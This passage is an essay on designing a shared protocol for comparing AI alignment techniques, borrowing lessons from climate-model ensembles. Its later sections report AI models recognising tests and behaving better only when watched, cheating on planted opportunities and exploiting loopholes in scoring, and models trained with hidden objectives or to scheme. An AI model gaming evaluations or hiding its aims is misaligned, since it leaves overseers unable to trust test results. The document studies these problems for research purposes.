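| Compliance with jailbreaks | 67 | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | 60 | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
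| Privacy violation | 57 | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | 41 | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | 40 | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39 | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 26 | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, and the gains persisted on the larger models. In four cases the larger model came from a different family, which makes the result more impressive. But it slightly overstates the gains, because Chen and colleagues had used the same benchmark to choose which method to try on the larger models.

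The methods also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check on general ability did not flag these drops because, with only 200 test prompts, it can detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents had about 150 attempts per failure and could learn from their results. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents left to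 choose their own, which is perhaps a more informative result.

The largest model in the transfer test has 14 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-397B has 28 times as many, though it uses only 17 billion of them at a time. It is unclear exactly how far the test is from frontier scale, because the leading companies do not publish the sizes of their best models. Frontier models also go through long reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through it.

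Agents also reduced all ten failures together in larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The agents in these experiments developed their methods on the large model itself, so the results are good evidence that the search works at that scale, but no evidence that the method that works best on a small model would also work best on a large one.

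The one direct attempt to transfer a method from a small open model to a production model failed. In the April study, Anthropic had agents look for ways to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's answers, a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model ends up no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, the agents reached 0.97, against 0.23 for two human researchers. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so this isn't strong evidence that transfer is impossible. But it suggests that agents exploit peculiarities of the models they are given, and humans competing on a leaderboard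 might well do the same.

A joint project could require each group to submit results at three or four model sizes, to test whether the techniques rank in the same order at each size.

### A common base at the end of 2026

Google's Gemma 3 family would suit that kind of test. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Transcoders reproduce a layer's computation in a form that is easier to read. The largest model is a hundred times the size of the smallest, compared with at most 4.7 times in the transfer test by Chen and colleagues. The release also includes versions for the chat-trained models and tools that span several layers. Anyone can download the tools, or browse them on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, without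 writing code. The site has also added newer tools, including the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens.

Gemma 3 is already getting old. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues used a model from its successor, Gemma 4, as their auditor. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders, so organisers can't count on an equally complete set of tools for each new generation.

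Other open models would cover what Gemma lacks:

- OLMo 2, whose developers have published all of its training data and code, so that organisers can work a flaw into its original training, as Szablewski and colleagues did
- the AuditBench models, which come in a Llama version with 70 billion parameters and a cheaper Qwen version with 14 billion
- the 61 matched organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* and the 96 imitators, for testing whether a technique's success depends on how the flaw got in
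- Qwen3-32B, for censorship that nobody planted as a test

Groups comparing training methods could adapt the benchmarks and agent software that Chen and colleagues have released. Barez and colleagues supply code notebooks that reproduce key findings from many interpretability methods. A protocol could have each group reproduce one of these findings before submitting anything new, which would catch faulty installations early.

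The answers for the published organisms are also public, so participants in a competition could study AuditBench's 14 behaviours beforehand or recognise a model they had already seen. The organisers could use the published models for practice and to check that everyone's software works, but they would have to build new ones, with new flaws, for the comparison itself.

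## What does disagreement between results tell us?

Groups that apply their techniques to the same models under the same protocol will still report different numbers. Climate scientists have argued for about twenty years over how to interpret such a spread. At first they mostly averaged the climate models' results and treated the range as the uncertainty. Many still do, although the IPCC no longer relies on the plain average for its projections of global temperature. Alignment researchers can borrow some of the alternatives to plain averaging, but they first have to decide whether their numbers are rival estimates of one fact or scores in a competition, a question that climate modellers can usually treat as settled.

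### An ensemble of opportunity

The average of several coupled models usually matches observations better than any single model does, as it did in the first atmospheric project. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the usual explanation, which is that the average should do better to the extent that the models' errors are independent, because one model's excess rain then offsets another's shortage.

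*The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) examines how far real collections of models meet that condition. Such a collection is an "ensemble of opportunity". The organisers ask anyone willing to contribute, so which models are included depends on interest, funding and spare computing time. The collection is neither a random nor a systematic sample of possible models. If six models out of ten show less rain in Spain, that does not make the chance of less rain 60 per cent, and a different set of volunteers could change the figure even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

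Modelling groups also tune their models to the same target, the observed climate. Once a model matches it, the group rarely looks for other settings that fit the past equally well but give a different future. In 2007 the main models had climate sensitivities of about 2.0 to 4.5 degrees Celsius for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Studies based on observations and simpler models found a substantial probability of values above 4.5, perhaps as high as 6. Tebaldi and Knutti concluded that the range of the models is probably a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

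Then there are the errors that models share. Their grids are about equally coarse, so they miss the same small processes. Their builders tune them to the same observations and sometimes borrow whole components from each other. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from model to model and leaves the common ones in place. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose every model's error has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. For an average of n models:

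variance of the average's error = ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 100 models cuts the typical error to 0.1 degrees. If ρ is 0.5, averaging four models cuts it to 0.79 degrees, and averaging 100 cuts it only to 0.71. An analyst can't detect this from the spread, because the shared half of the error moves every model the same way. Treating the 100 models as independent would lead the analyst to calculate an error of 0.07 degrees, a tenth of the true error.

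Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy*, found that most models in CMIP's fifth phase had strong ties to their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with other models. Kuma and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, later traced the ancestry of the code itself. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, they sorted 167 models into 12 families by the code for atmospheric physics, the part that contributes most to uncertainty about climate sensitivity. Models in the same family often have similar sensitivities. Weighting the models by family removed part of the difference in sensitivity between the fifth and sixth phases, so part of the apparent change in the science was probably a change in which families had more models.

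Shared errors also persist, and *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases* (Brown, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) reviews those that have survived several generations of CMIP. Models still simulate sea surfaces that are too warm in the southeast Pacific and southeast Atlantic, and too cold in parts of the North Atlantic. A group that checked its new model only against other groups' models would miss these errors.

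In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considered several arguments for trusting a prediction because models agree on it, and found that none worked for the climate models of the time. If we knew that at least one model in the set was right about the question, then a prediction they all shared would have to be right, but nobody knows that. Parker's conclusion concerns agreement alone, and scientists have other reasons to expect warming, including the physics of carbon dioxide.

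Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, accepts that agreement often fails to confirm a hypothesis but does not attribute this to the models. In Dethier's view, agreement is a reliable sign only when the hypotheses under consideration exclude each other. A planted flaw would meet this condition if the organisers say that a model has exactly one of 14 hidden behaviours, because each result that supports one behaviour then counts against the other 13. Agreement that a particular component takes part in a behaviour would be less reliable, since other components may take part too.

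### Weighting by accuracy and independence

Early attempts at the obvious remedy, giving some models more weight than others, made one of the problems worse. Tebaldi and Knutti describe a scheme from 2002 that gave more weight to models that matched the present climate and projected a change close to the weighted average. In the example they give, 48 per cent of the models projected that summers around the Mediterranean would warm by more than 4 degrees by the end of the century, and 14 per cent projected more than 5. The weighting changed those figures to 100 per cent and 0. Critics replied that models may agree because they are related.

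Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, do the opposite and penalise resemblance. Their weight for model i is:

w_i = exp(−(D_i ÷ s_D)²) ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−(S_ij ÷ s_S)²))

The sum Σ runs over every model j other than i. The symbols are:

- D_i, the distance between model i and the observations, such as the typical size of its errors in a map of temperature
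- S_ij, the distance between model i and model j, measured in a similar way
- s_D, a constant that sets how quickly a model loses weight as its errors grow
- s_S, a constant that sets how close two models must be to count as near-copies

The top of the fraction measures accuracy. It equals 1 for a perfect model, 0.37 when D_i equals s_D, and 0.02 when D_i is twice s_D. The bottom counts how many times the model is effectively present, which is 1 if no other model resembles it and 2 if it has an exact copy. The analyst then divides each weight by the total of all the weights so that they add up to 1.

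In a simple example, three models are equally accurate, but the first two are identical and the third is very different. All three have the same numerator, k. The distance between the identical models is 0, and exp(0) is 1, while the third model is so far from both that its term is practically 0. The denominator is therefore 2 for each identical model and 1 for the third. The raw weights are k/2, k/2 and k, which normalize to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the identical models project 5 degrees of warming and the third projects 3, the plain average is 4.3 and the weighted average is 4.0, the same as if only one of the identical models had been submitted.

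The weights depend heavily on the two constants, which somebody has to choose. To set s_D, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, treated one model as the real world, weighted the others by how well they matched its past, and checked whether its future fell inside the central 80 per cent of the weighted projections. They repeated this with other models as the real world and chose the smallest s_D, meaning the harshest weighting, for which the check succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. To set s_S, they used repeated runs of a single model, which they knew to be copies that differ only by chance. Applied to 33 models from the sixth phase under a scenario of very high emissions, the weights lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7 degrees.

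Equal weights are hard to defend for some questions, such as Arctic sea ice, the example Knutti and colleagues use. Some models simulate almost no September ice today, and others simulate more in 2100 than the Arctic has now. Knutti and colleagues ask which models are adequate for predicting sea ice instead of which is best overall, which helps because a model can then get a low weight for ice and a high one for something else.

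If two independently built models both come close to the truth, they will resemble each other, and the formula will treat them as copies. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little in their case, since the typical model is much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other. The problem could be serious outside climate science. When researchers look for the components behind a known behaviour, two unrelated methods might both get the answer exactly right, and each would then lose half its weight. An alignment version should measure resemblance by shared code, shared training data and shared mistakes, and exclude the answers that both methods got right.

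### The warm models of the sixth phase

Until its sixth assessment, the IPCC mostly weighted every model equally. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a guest article by researchers who had made the same case in *Nature*, explains that this had worked tolerably well because the models' range of climate sensitivities happened to match the range that other evidence supported. In CMIP's sixth phase, the two ranges no longer matched. Of the new models, 27 per cent had a higher sensitivity than any model in the fifth phase, and 18 per cent exceeded 5 degrees. Meanwhile, a large review of historical temperatures, ancient climates and physical processes had narrowed the likely range to between 2.6 and 4.1 degrees. Studies also found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly.

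The IPCC therefore stopped using the plain average of the models for global temperature. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by their agreement with observed warming, then combined them with a simple climate model tuned to the new evidence on sensitivity. This gave 0.2 to 0.7 degrees less warming in 2100 than the plain average, depending on the scenario.

The adjusted projections covered little beyond global temperature and sea level, so anyone studying regional rainfall or heatwaves still had to use the raw models. The guest authors suggest two solutions. The first is to keep only models whose transient climate response (the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year) is between 1.4 and 2.2 degrees, which discards 40 per cent of the models. The second is to examine each model's results when it reaches a given level of global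 warming, such as 2 degrees, rather than in 2100. Warm and cool models can then both contribute, although someone still has to estimate when the world will reach 2 degrees.

They did not want the warm models deleted, because a sensitivity above 5 degrees still had a probability of more than 5 per cent, and studies of the worst cases need such models. But Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to any discounting in a letter to *Nature* headed *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*.

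Later work has given the objectors some support. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, tested models against satellite measurements from 2001 to 2023, looking separately at the trends in the sunlight the Earth reflects and the heat it sends to space. The models with low sensitivity, 2.93 degrees or below, all fell outside the observed range.

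Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, argue that natural fluctuations had held down surface warming in recent decades, so temperature-based tests had been unfair to the warm models. Knutti, who helped to design the weighting formula, is a co-author. The paper estimates the transient response at 1.9 to 2.6 degrees. More than half of that range lies above the cut-off of 2.2 that the guest authors had proposed four years earlier. The comparison is rough, because the cut-off came from a 66 per cent range and the new estimate is a 90 per cent range.

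I don't think this justifies the plain average, which depended on who had submitted models and would have been right only by luck. But the assessors' alternative depended on one particular test, and a different test supported the opposite conclusion. Weighting alignment methods by their record on planted flaws carries the same risk, because that record might be quite different on flaws that someone else had planted.

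### Two meanings of spread

Climate models that project the warming in 2100 under a given scenario are all estimating the same number. Some alignment results are also estimates of a single number. Suppose three interpretability methods estimate how much a model's preference for the right answer falls when a certain component stops working, and they give 0.30, 0.34 and 0.10. There is a correct answer, so the spread bears on how uncertain we should be, and the lessons from climate science apply. For example, if the first two methods are variants of attribution patching, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

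Before pooling the three figures, someone should check that the methods estimate the same thing. "Stops working" could mean setting the component's activity to zero, or replacing it with the activity from another input. These two experiments have different correct answers, so 0.10 may be a correct estimate of a different quantity. Fixing the replacement input, as Mueller and colleagues do, removes this source of disagreement.

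Now suppose that three training techniques reduce a model's deceptive answers by 80, 70 and 30 per cent. All three results can be exactly right, because the spread is a difference in performance. The average, 60 per cent, doesn't describe any technique that anyone could use, and a wide spread is good news for a developer who can choose the best. Weighting the results for independence also has no purpose here, because if two techniques turn out to be the same, the developer just has one fewer to choose from.

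One submission can contain both estimates and measures of performance. When ten groups audit a model for a hidden flaw, each group's diagnosis is an estimate, and it makes sense to pool the ten diagnoses, giving less weight to groups that used nearly the same tool. Each group's success rate over many models measures performance, and averaging the ten rates would not help a developer choose a tool. Likewise, a circuit is an estimate of which components matter, while its faithfulness score measures how well the method did.

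A technique may remove more deception simply because its inventors applied it more strongly and accepted more damage to the model. In the study by Chen and colleagues, every winning method made the model worse at following instructions. Organisers could ask each group for results at several strengths, then compare the techniques at the point where general ability has fallen by 2 points. This would adapt the climate scientists' second solution, which is to compare climate models at 2 degrees of warming.

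### Do alignment methods share errors?

There are good reasons to expect interpretability methods to make some of the same mistakes. Many descend from a few ideas, researchers develop them on the same handful of open models, and the judge that scores the results is often an AI model. The direct evidence is thin. On the arithmetic task in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, every method did about as well as chance on one model, but there may have been nothing for them to find. In AuditBench, the tools that read activations did worse on the same group of models, those trained hardest not to confess. However, combining circuit methods has brought some gains, which could not happen if the methods all made identical mistakes.

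*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case, comparing five AI climate models from AIMIP with five conventional ones. For monthly temperatures over land, the variance between models was 0.73 squared degrees among the AI models and 2.18 among the conventional ones. The AI models probably agreed so well because they had all learned the seasons from the same reconstruction of past weather. With the sea 2 degrees warmer, their variance roughly doubled, to 1.42, so their close agreement under familiar conditions was a poor guide to their behavior under unfamiliar ones. Alignment methods that were all developed on the same small open models might well agree closely on those models and diverge on others.

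Planted flaws let alignment researchers measure shared errors directly, which climate scientists cannot do for projections of the future. Suppose two auditing tools each miss 20 of 100 planted flaws. If their misses are independent, they will both miss about 4 flaws, and together they will find about 96. If they miss 15 of the same flaws, together they will find 85, only five more than either finds alone. A joint comparison would produce this count of shared misses without extra testing, provided that groups submit a result for every model and not just a total. The count would hold only for flaws like the planted ones.

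### Dividing up the variation

Climate scientists try to separate the sources of spread before they interpret it. Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking of climate models*, list four: the chaotic fluctuations of the climate itself, the structure of the models, the external data that drive them, and the choice of scenario for the future. In a comparison of alignment techniques, the sources would be the technique, the shared model, the random seed, the harness and the team that did the work. Each score is then a sum:

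score = overall average + technique + shared model + harness + team + interactions + chance

Every term is a departure from the overall average. The technique term, for example, is the number of points by which a technique beats the average across all the models, harnesses and teams. An interaction is whatever remains when two factors together do something that neither does alone, and it can be the whole story. In this invented example, techniques A, B and C have each produced a score on two shared models:

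| Technique | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |

All three techniques average 60, and so do both models, but a developer with something like model 1 should use A and a developer with something like model 2 should use C. A reader who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the choice of technique makes no difference. In terms of variance, the squared distances of the scores from 60 add up to 400. The technique and model averages account for none of that total, so the interaction accounts for all of it. AuditBench has a real interaction of this kind, because tools that read activations helped on some groups of models and hurt on others.

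With only one run in each cell, though, nobody could tell whether the interaction in the table was luck, so the organisers would need to run each cell with several seeds. If repeated runs of one technique on one model have a standard deviation of 3 points and each cell is an average of five runs, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 2 points, and a gap of 20 is very unlikely to be luck. If the standard deviation is 15 points and there is one run per cell, the standard error is about 21 points, and a gap of 20 could easily be luck.

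Too few seeds also make techniques look more different than they are. Landsberg and colleagues note this problem in their own method, which treats the variance among a model's runs as chance and the variance among the models' averages as disagreement between models. An average of five runs still contains a fifth of the chance variance. Among the AI models, the variance among runs was 2.37, so about 0.47 of the 0.73 they attribute to disagreement between models may be chance. They found that a statistical correction shrinks these estimates but does not change the contrast with conventional models. When alignment techniques perform similarly, a correction of that size could determine whether there is any difference to report.

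Studying the harness takes less compute than studying the other factors. If groups submit their trained models or saved transcripts, the organisers can score them all with two harnesses and measure how much the scores change, without any retraining. Where the harness also controls the prompts and tools, the organisers have to run the models again, which still takes much less compute than training them.

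### When several teams get the same data

Most comparisons of alignment techniques don't consider the research team as a source of disagreement, and research in other fields suggests that they should. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018) gave 29 teams the same football records and asked them all whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, a difference that came from their choices of method.

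Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a larger exercise in 2020, in which 70 teams used one set of brain scans to test nine hypotheses. The teams often disagreed on whether the scans supported a hypothesis, but their intermediate maps of brain activity were often very similar, even between teams that reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement therefore arose in the last steps, such as deciding how strong a signal had to be to count. A protocol that collected only the conclusions would have made the teams' results look more different than they were. This is a strong argument for asking alignment groups to submit their confidence and intermediate results as well as a yes or no.

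The closest equivalent in alignment is a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could send the model messages but had neither its weights nor its training data, did not. This is useful evidence that hidden objectives can be discovered, and weaker evidence that access matters. The exercise can't show how much each technique contributed, because each team chose its own mixture of techniques and no two teams used the same one. In the terms of the sum above, technique, team and access all varied together.

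To separate the effect of a technique from the effect of the team using it, at least two teams need to use the same technique, ideally its inventors and a group that works only from the written description. If three teams each ran three techniques on four shared models with five seeds, the comparison would take 180 training runs. In a smaller plan, the inventors would run their own techniques on all four models, which takes 60 runs, and one other team would repeat each technique on a single model, which adds 15. The organisers would learn roughly how much each technique's results depend on who uses it, but not whether that dependence changes from model to model.

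Even a well-designed comparison describes only the techniques and models it includes. The organisers can choose the shared models deliberately, for example to cover several sizes and several ways of planting a flaw. But the techniques will still be an ensemble of opportunity, made up of those that groups are willing to submit.

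## Would a common protocol be gamed, or narrow the research?

Groups that submit a technique to a joint comparison want it to do well, and because the protocol is published, they may tune the technique to the test instead of the problem. Even if a group acts in good faith, the AI model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. And if the comparison becomes important enough, the whole field may drift towards work that scores well in it. Climate scientists have decades of experience with tuning and with a dominant project, but not with a subject that changes its behaviour when it is studied.

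### Tuning to the historical record

Climate models contain numbers that theory and observation don't determine precisely, such as the speed at which ice crystals fall inside clouds. Modellers tune these numbers, adjusting them until the simulated climate looks right. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that 22 of 23 modelling centres polled in 2014 said they did this. Most of this tuning is uncontroversial. For example, the energy entering the simulated Earth has to match the energy leaving it fairly closely, because a change of 1 watt per square metre typically shifts the global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees.

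The controversial target is the warming of about 1 degree since the start of the industrial era. It is the obvious test of a climate model, but every modeller knows the answer in advance. In the poll, 35 per cent of centres rated it a very important or decisive target, while 30 per cent would not consider it at all during development. A close match may therefore be evidence of a good model at one centre, and only a sign that the model was tuned to match the record at another.

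Hourdin and colleagues use a simple approximation that shows why this matters:

warming ≈ F ÷ (κ − λ)

F is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, from greenhouse gases, pollution and other influences. κ measures how readily the deep ocean takes up heat. λ is a negative number that measures how strongly the climate resists warming, so a value closer to zero means a more sensitive climate. These two invented models use values of κ and λ from within the range of real ones:

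| Model | F today | κ | λ | Warming so far (°C) | Warming when F reaches 4 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.86 | 2.9 |

Model B is much more sensitive, but in it pollution particles have also cancelled more of the greenhouse heating by reflecting sunlight. These two differences offset each other in the past but won't in a future dominated by greenhouse gases, so we can't use the historical record to decide which model to believe.

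A climate model can match observed warming better when part of its physics is less realistic. GFDL-CM3, an American model, simulated too little warming over the twentieth century. After freezing the design, its developers found that they could get more realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size than observations support.

Some groups openly tune their models to match past warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015), in *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model*, explain how they set their model's sensitivity to about 3 degrees for this purpose. Whether such openness was new is disputed. Hourdin and colleagues note that CMIP's fifth phase did not require groups to document their tuning, and suggest that some modellers feared openness would give arguments to people who doubt climate projections. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, rejected a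 claim in *Science* that modellers had long avoided the subject.

Hourdin and colleagues recommend that every group state what it tuned its model to match, so that analysts know which results count as tests. They also suggest running models on prehistoric climates such as the last ice age, which could rule out some models that match the recent record for the wrong reasons. An alignment protocol could easily copy the first idea by asking each group which benchmarks it looked at while developing its technique.

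### Tuning to a leaderboard

CMIP publishes no overall ranking, and Hassler and colleagues insist that benchmarking climate models is not about finding the best one. AI companies compete for rank. On Chatbot Arena, a website that became the best-known ranking of chatbots, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site converts the votes into scores with a formula in which each model i has a strength π:

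probability that i beats j = π_i ÷ (π_i + π_j)

On the published scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Singh and colleagues also collected contests from the site themselves between January and March 2025, and found unreleased models running under false names. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

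Every score includes some luck, so the best score among several versions of a model will be too high on average, even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

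The margin of error on the identical copies was about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 points is unsurprising, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained several places without a better model. If those margins are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The gain would be larger with real versions, because they differ from one another. It's hard to say how much larger, because the paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

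Companies also received data from the contests. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the total, while 83 open-weight models together got 30 per cent. To measure how much this data helped, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

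| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena prompts (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

This shows that the data helps anyone who wants to climb the ranking. It is weaker evidence that the improvement is superficial, because training on conversations is unlikely to raise scores on a knowledge test anyway. Many of the study's authors, including its lead authors, work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and it has little bearing on the experiment with identical copies.

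An alignment group could exploit luck by training a model with 20 random seeds and submitting the best result. A protocol can prevent that by fixing the number of runs and requiring groups to submit them all.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It sometimes shows in the model's written reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that its scenario was probably fictional. The article also reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. Several of the open models that groups could share, including the Qwen family, are Chinese, so organisers can't avoid the problem by choosing open models.

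Awareness of a test can also show up only in a model's activations. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored how far that awareness had shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached the threshold for affecting a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. This omission is serious because nobody knows how to adjust the audit's results without an estimate.

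Two studies from November 2026 tried to measure the effect, and seem at first to disagree. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

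Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. They compared the models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what most people worry about. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

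The two results may be compatible. The line given to Fable 5.2 mentioned a test but also hinted at the test's purpose, which was to measure behaviour. On Hsu and Arnesen's account, that hint could have caused most of the effect.

OpenAI has since acknowledged the problem in *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), which discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, or whether a test result holds outside the test. The company also monitors models during training and use, simulates deployment and commissions adversarial audits.

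For a joint comparison, the danger is that awareness could reverse the ranking of techniques. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests. It fails at a rate s when it recognises the test and at a rate u when it doesn't:

failure rate in the tests = r × s + (1 − r) × u

In ordinary use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test, the failure rate is simply u. Here are two invented techniques:

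| What the technique teaches | r | s | u | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To behave well | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| To recognise tests | 90% | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 30% |

The second technique wins the comparison with half as many failures, but fails three times as often in use. This can happen without its inventors intending it. If training rewards good behaviour only in situations that look like tests, a model can earn the reward by learning to recognise them.

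There are signs that models behave better when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to scheme, or covertly pursue hidden aims. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the trained models reasoned more explicitly about being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed that awareness from the reasoning, and less common when they added it. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from greater awareness of being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

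The post on Fable 5.2 gives an informal example of a distorted ranking. On tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with an unintended loophole in its scoring, and the author's tentative impression is that it lies and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. If that is right, the threefold difference arises mostly because Fable 5.2 is better at spotting traps.

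Organisers can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because that awareness made Fable 5.2 look better and apparently made OpenAI's models look worse. They could run each test in several versions, some of which state its purpose, and report how much each technique's results change. A technique whose results change little deserves more trust. In the invented example, stating the purpose would cut the second technique's failures from 4.8 to 2 per cent and leave the first technique's at 10 per cent.

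Models' ability to recognise tests mainly affects comparisons of training techniques. If an auditing tool misses a planted flaw because the model recognised the test, the tool has still failed, and the organisers will know it. Test recognition matters even less when groups look for the circuit behind two-digit addition in a small model. Climate science offers little help with this problem. The closest precedent is perhaps AIMIP's ban on carbon dioxide as an input, which removed a cue that could identify the year, but a language model can recognise a test from almost anything about it.

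### Does a common project narrow a field?

CMIP's compulsory experiments add up to more than 850 simulated years, even without the run in which carbon dioxide quadruples. A centre that uses its computer time on them has less left for a finer grid or a new idea. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut argued in a 2020 history that CMIP has come to structure climate research, with centres organising model development around its phases. Bjorn Stevens, of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, argued in 2024 that operational services should take over the routine supply of climate projections so that CMIP could concentrate on research.

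The burden includes much clerical work. According to Hassler and colleagues, the organisers of the sixth phase hoped to evaluate every simulation automatically as it arrived. They failed because some centres could not deliver files in the agreed format, and even trivial departures from it broke the software.

Tuning can also discourage improvement. Hourdin and colleagues explain that a heavily tuned model contains errors that cancel each other. If a group replaces a faulty component with a better one, the remaining errors no longer cancel and the model's score may get worse. Alignment groups could have the same problem if, for instance, they adjusted everything else to suit a crude filter for harmful answers and then replaced the filter with a more accurate one. The old design would then score better on the shared metrics for a while.

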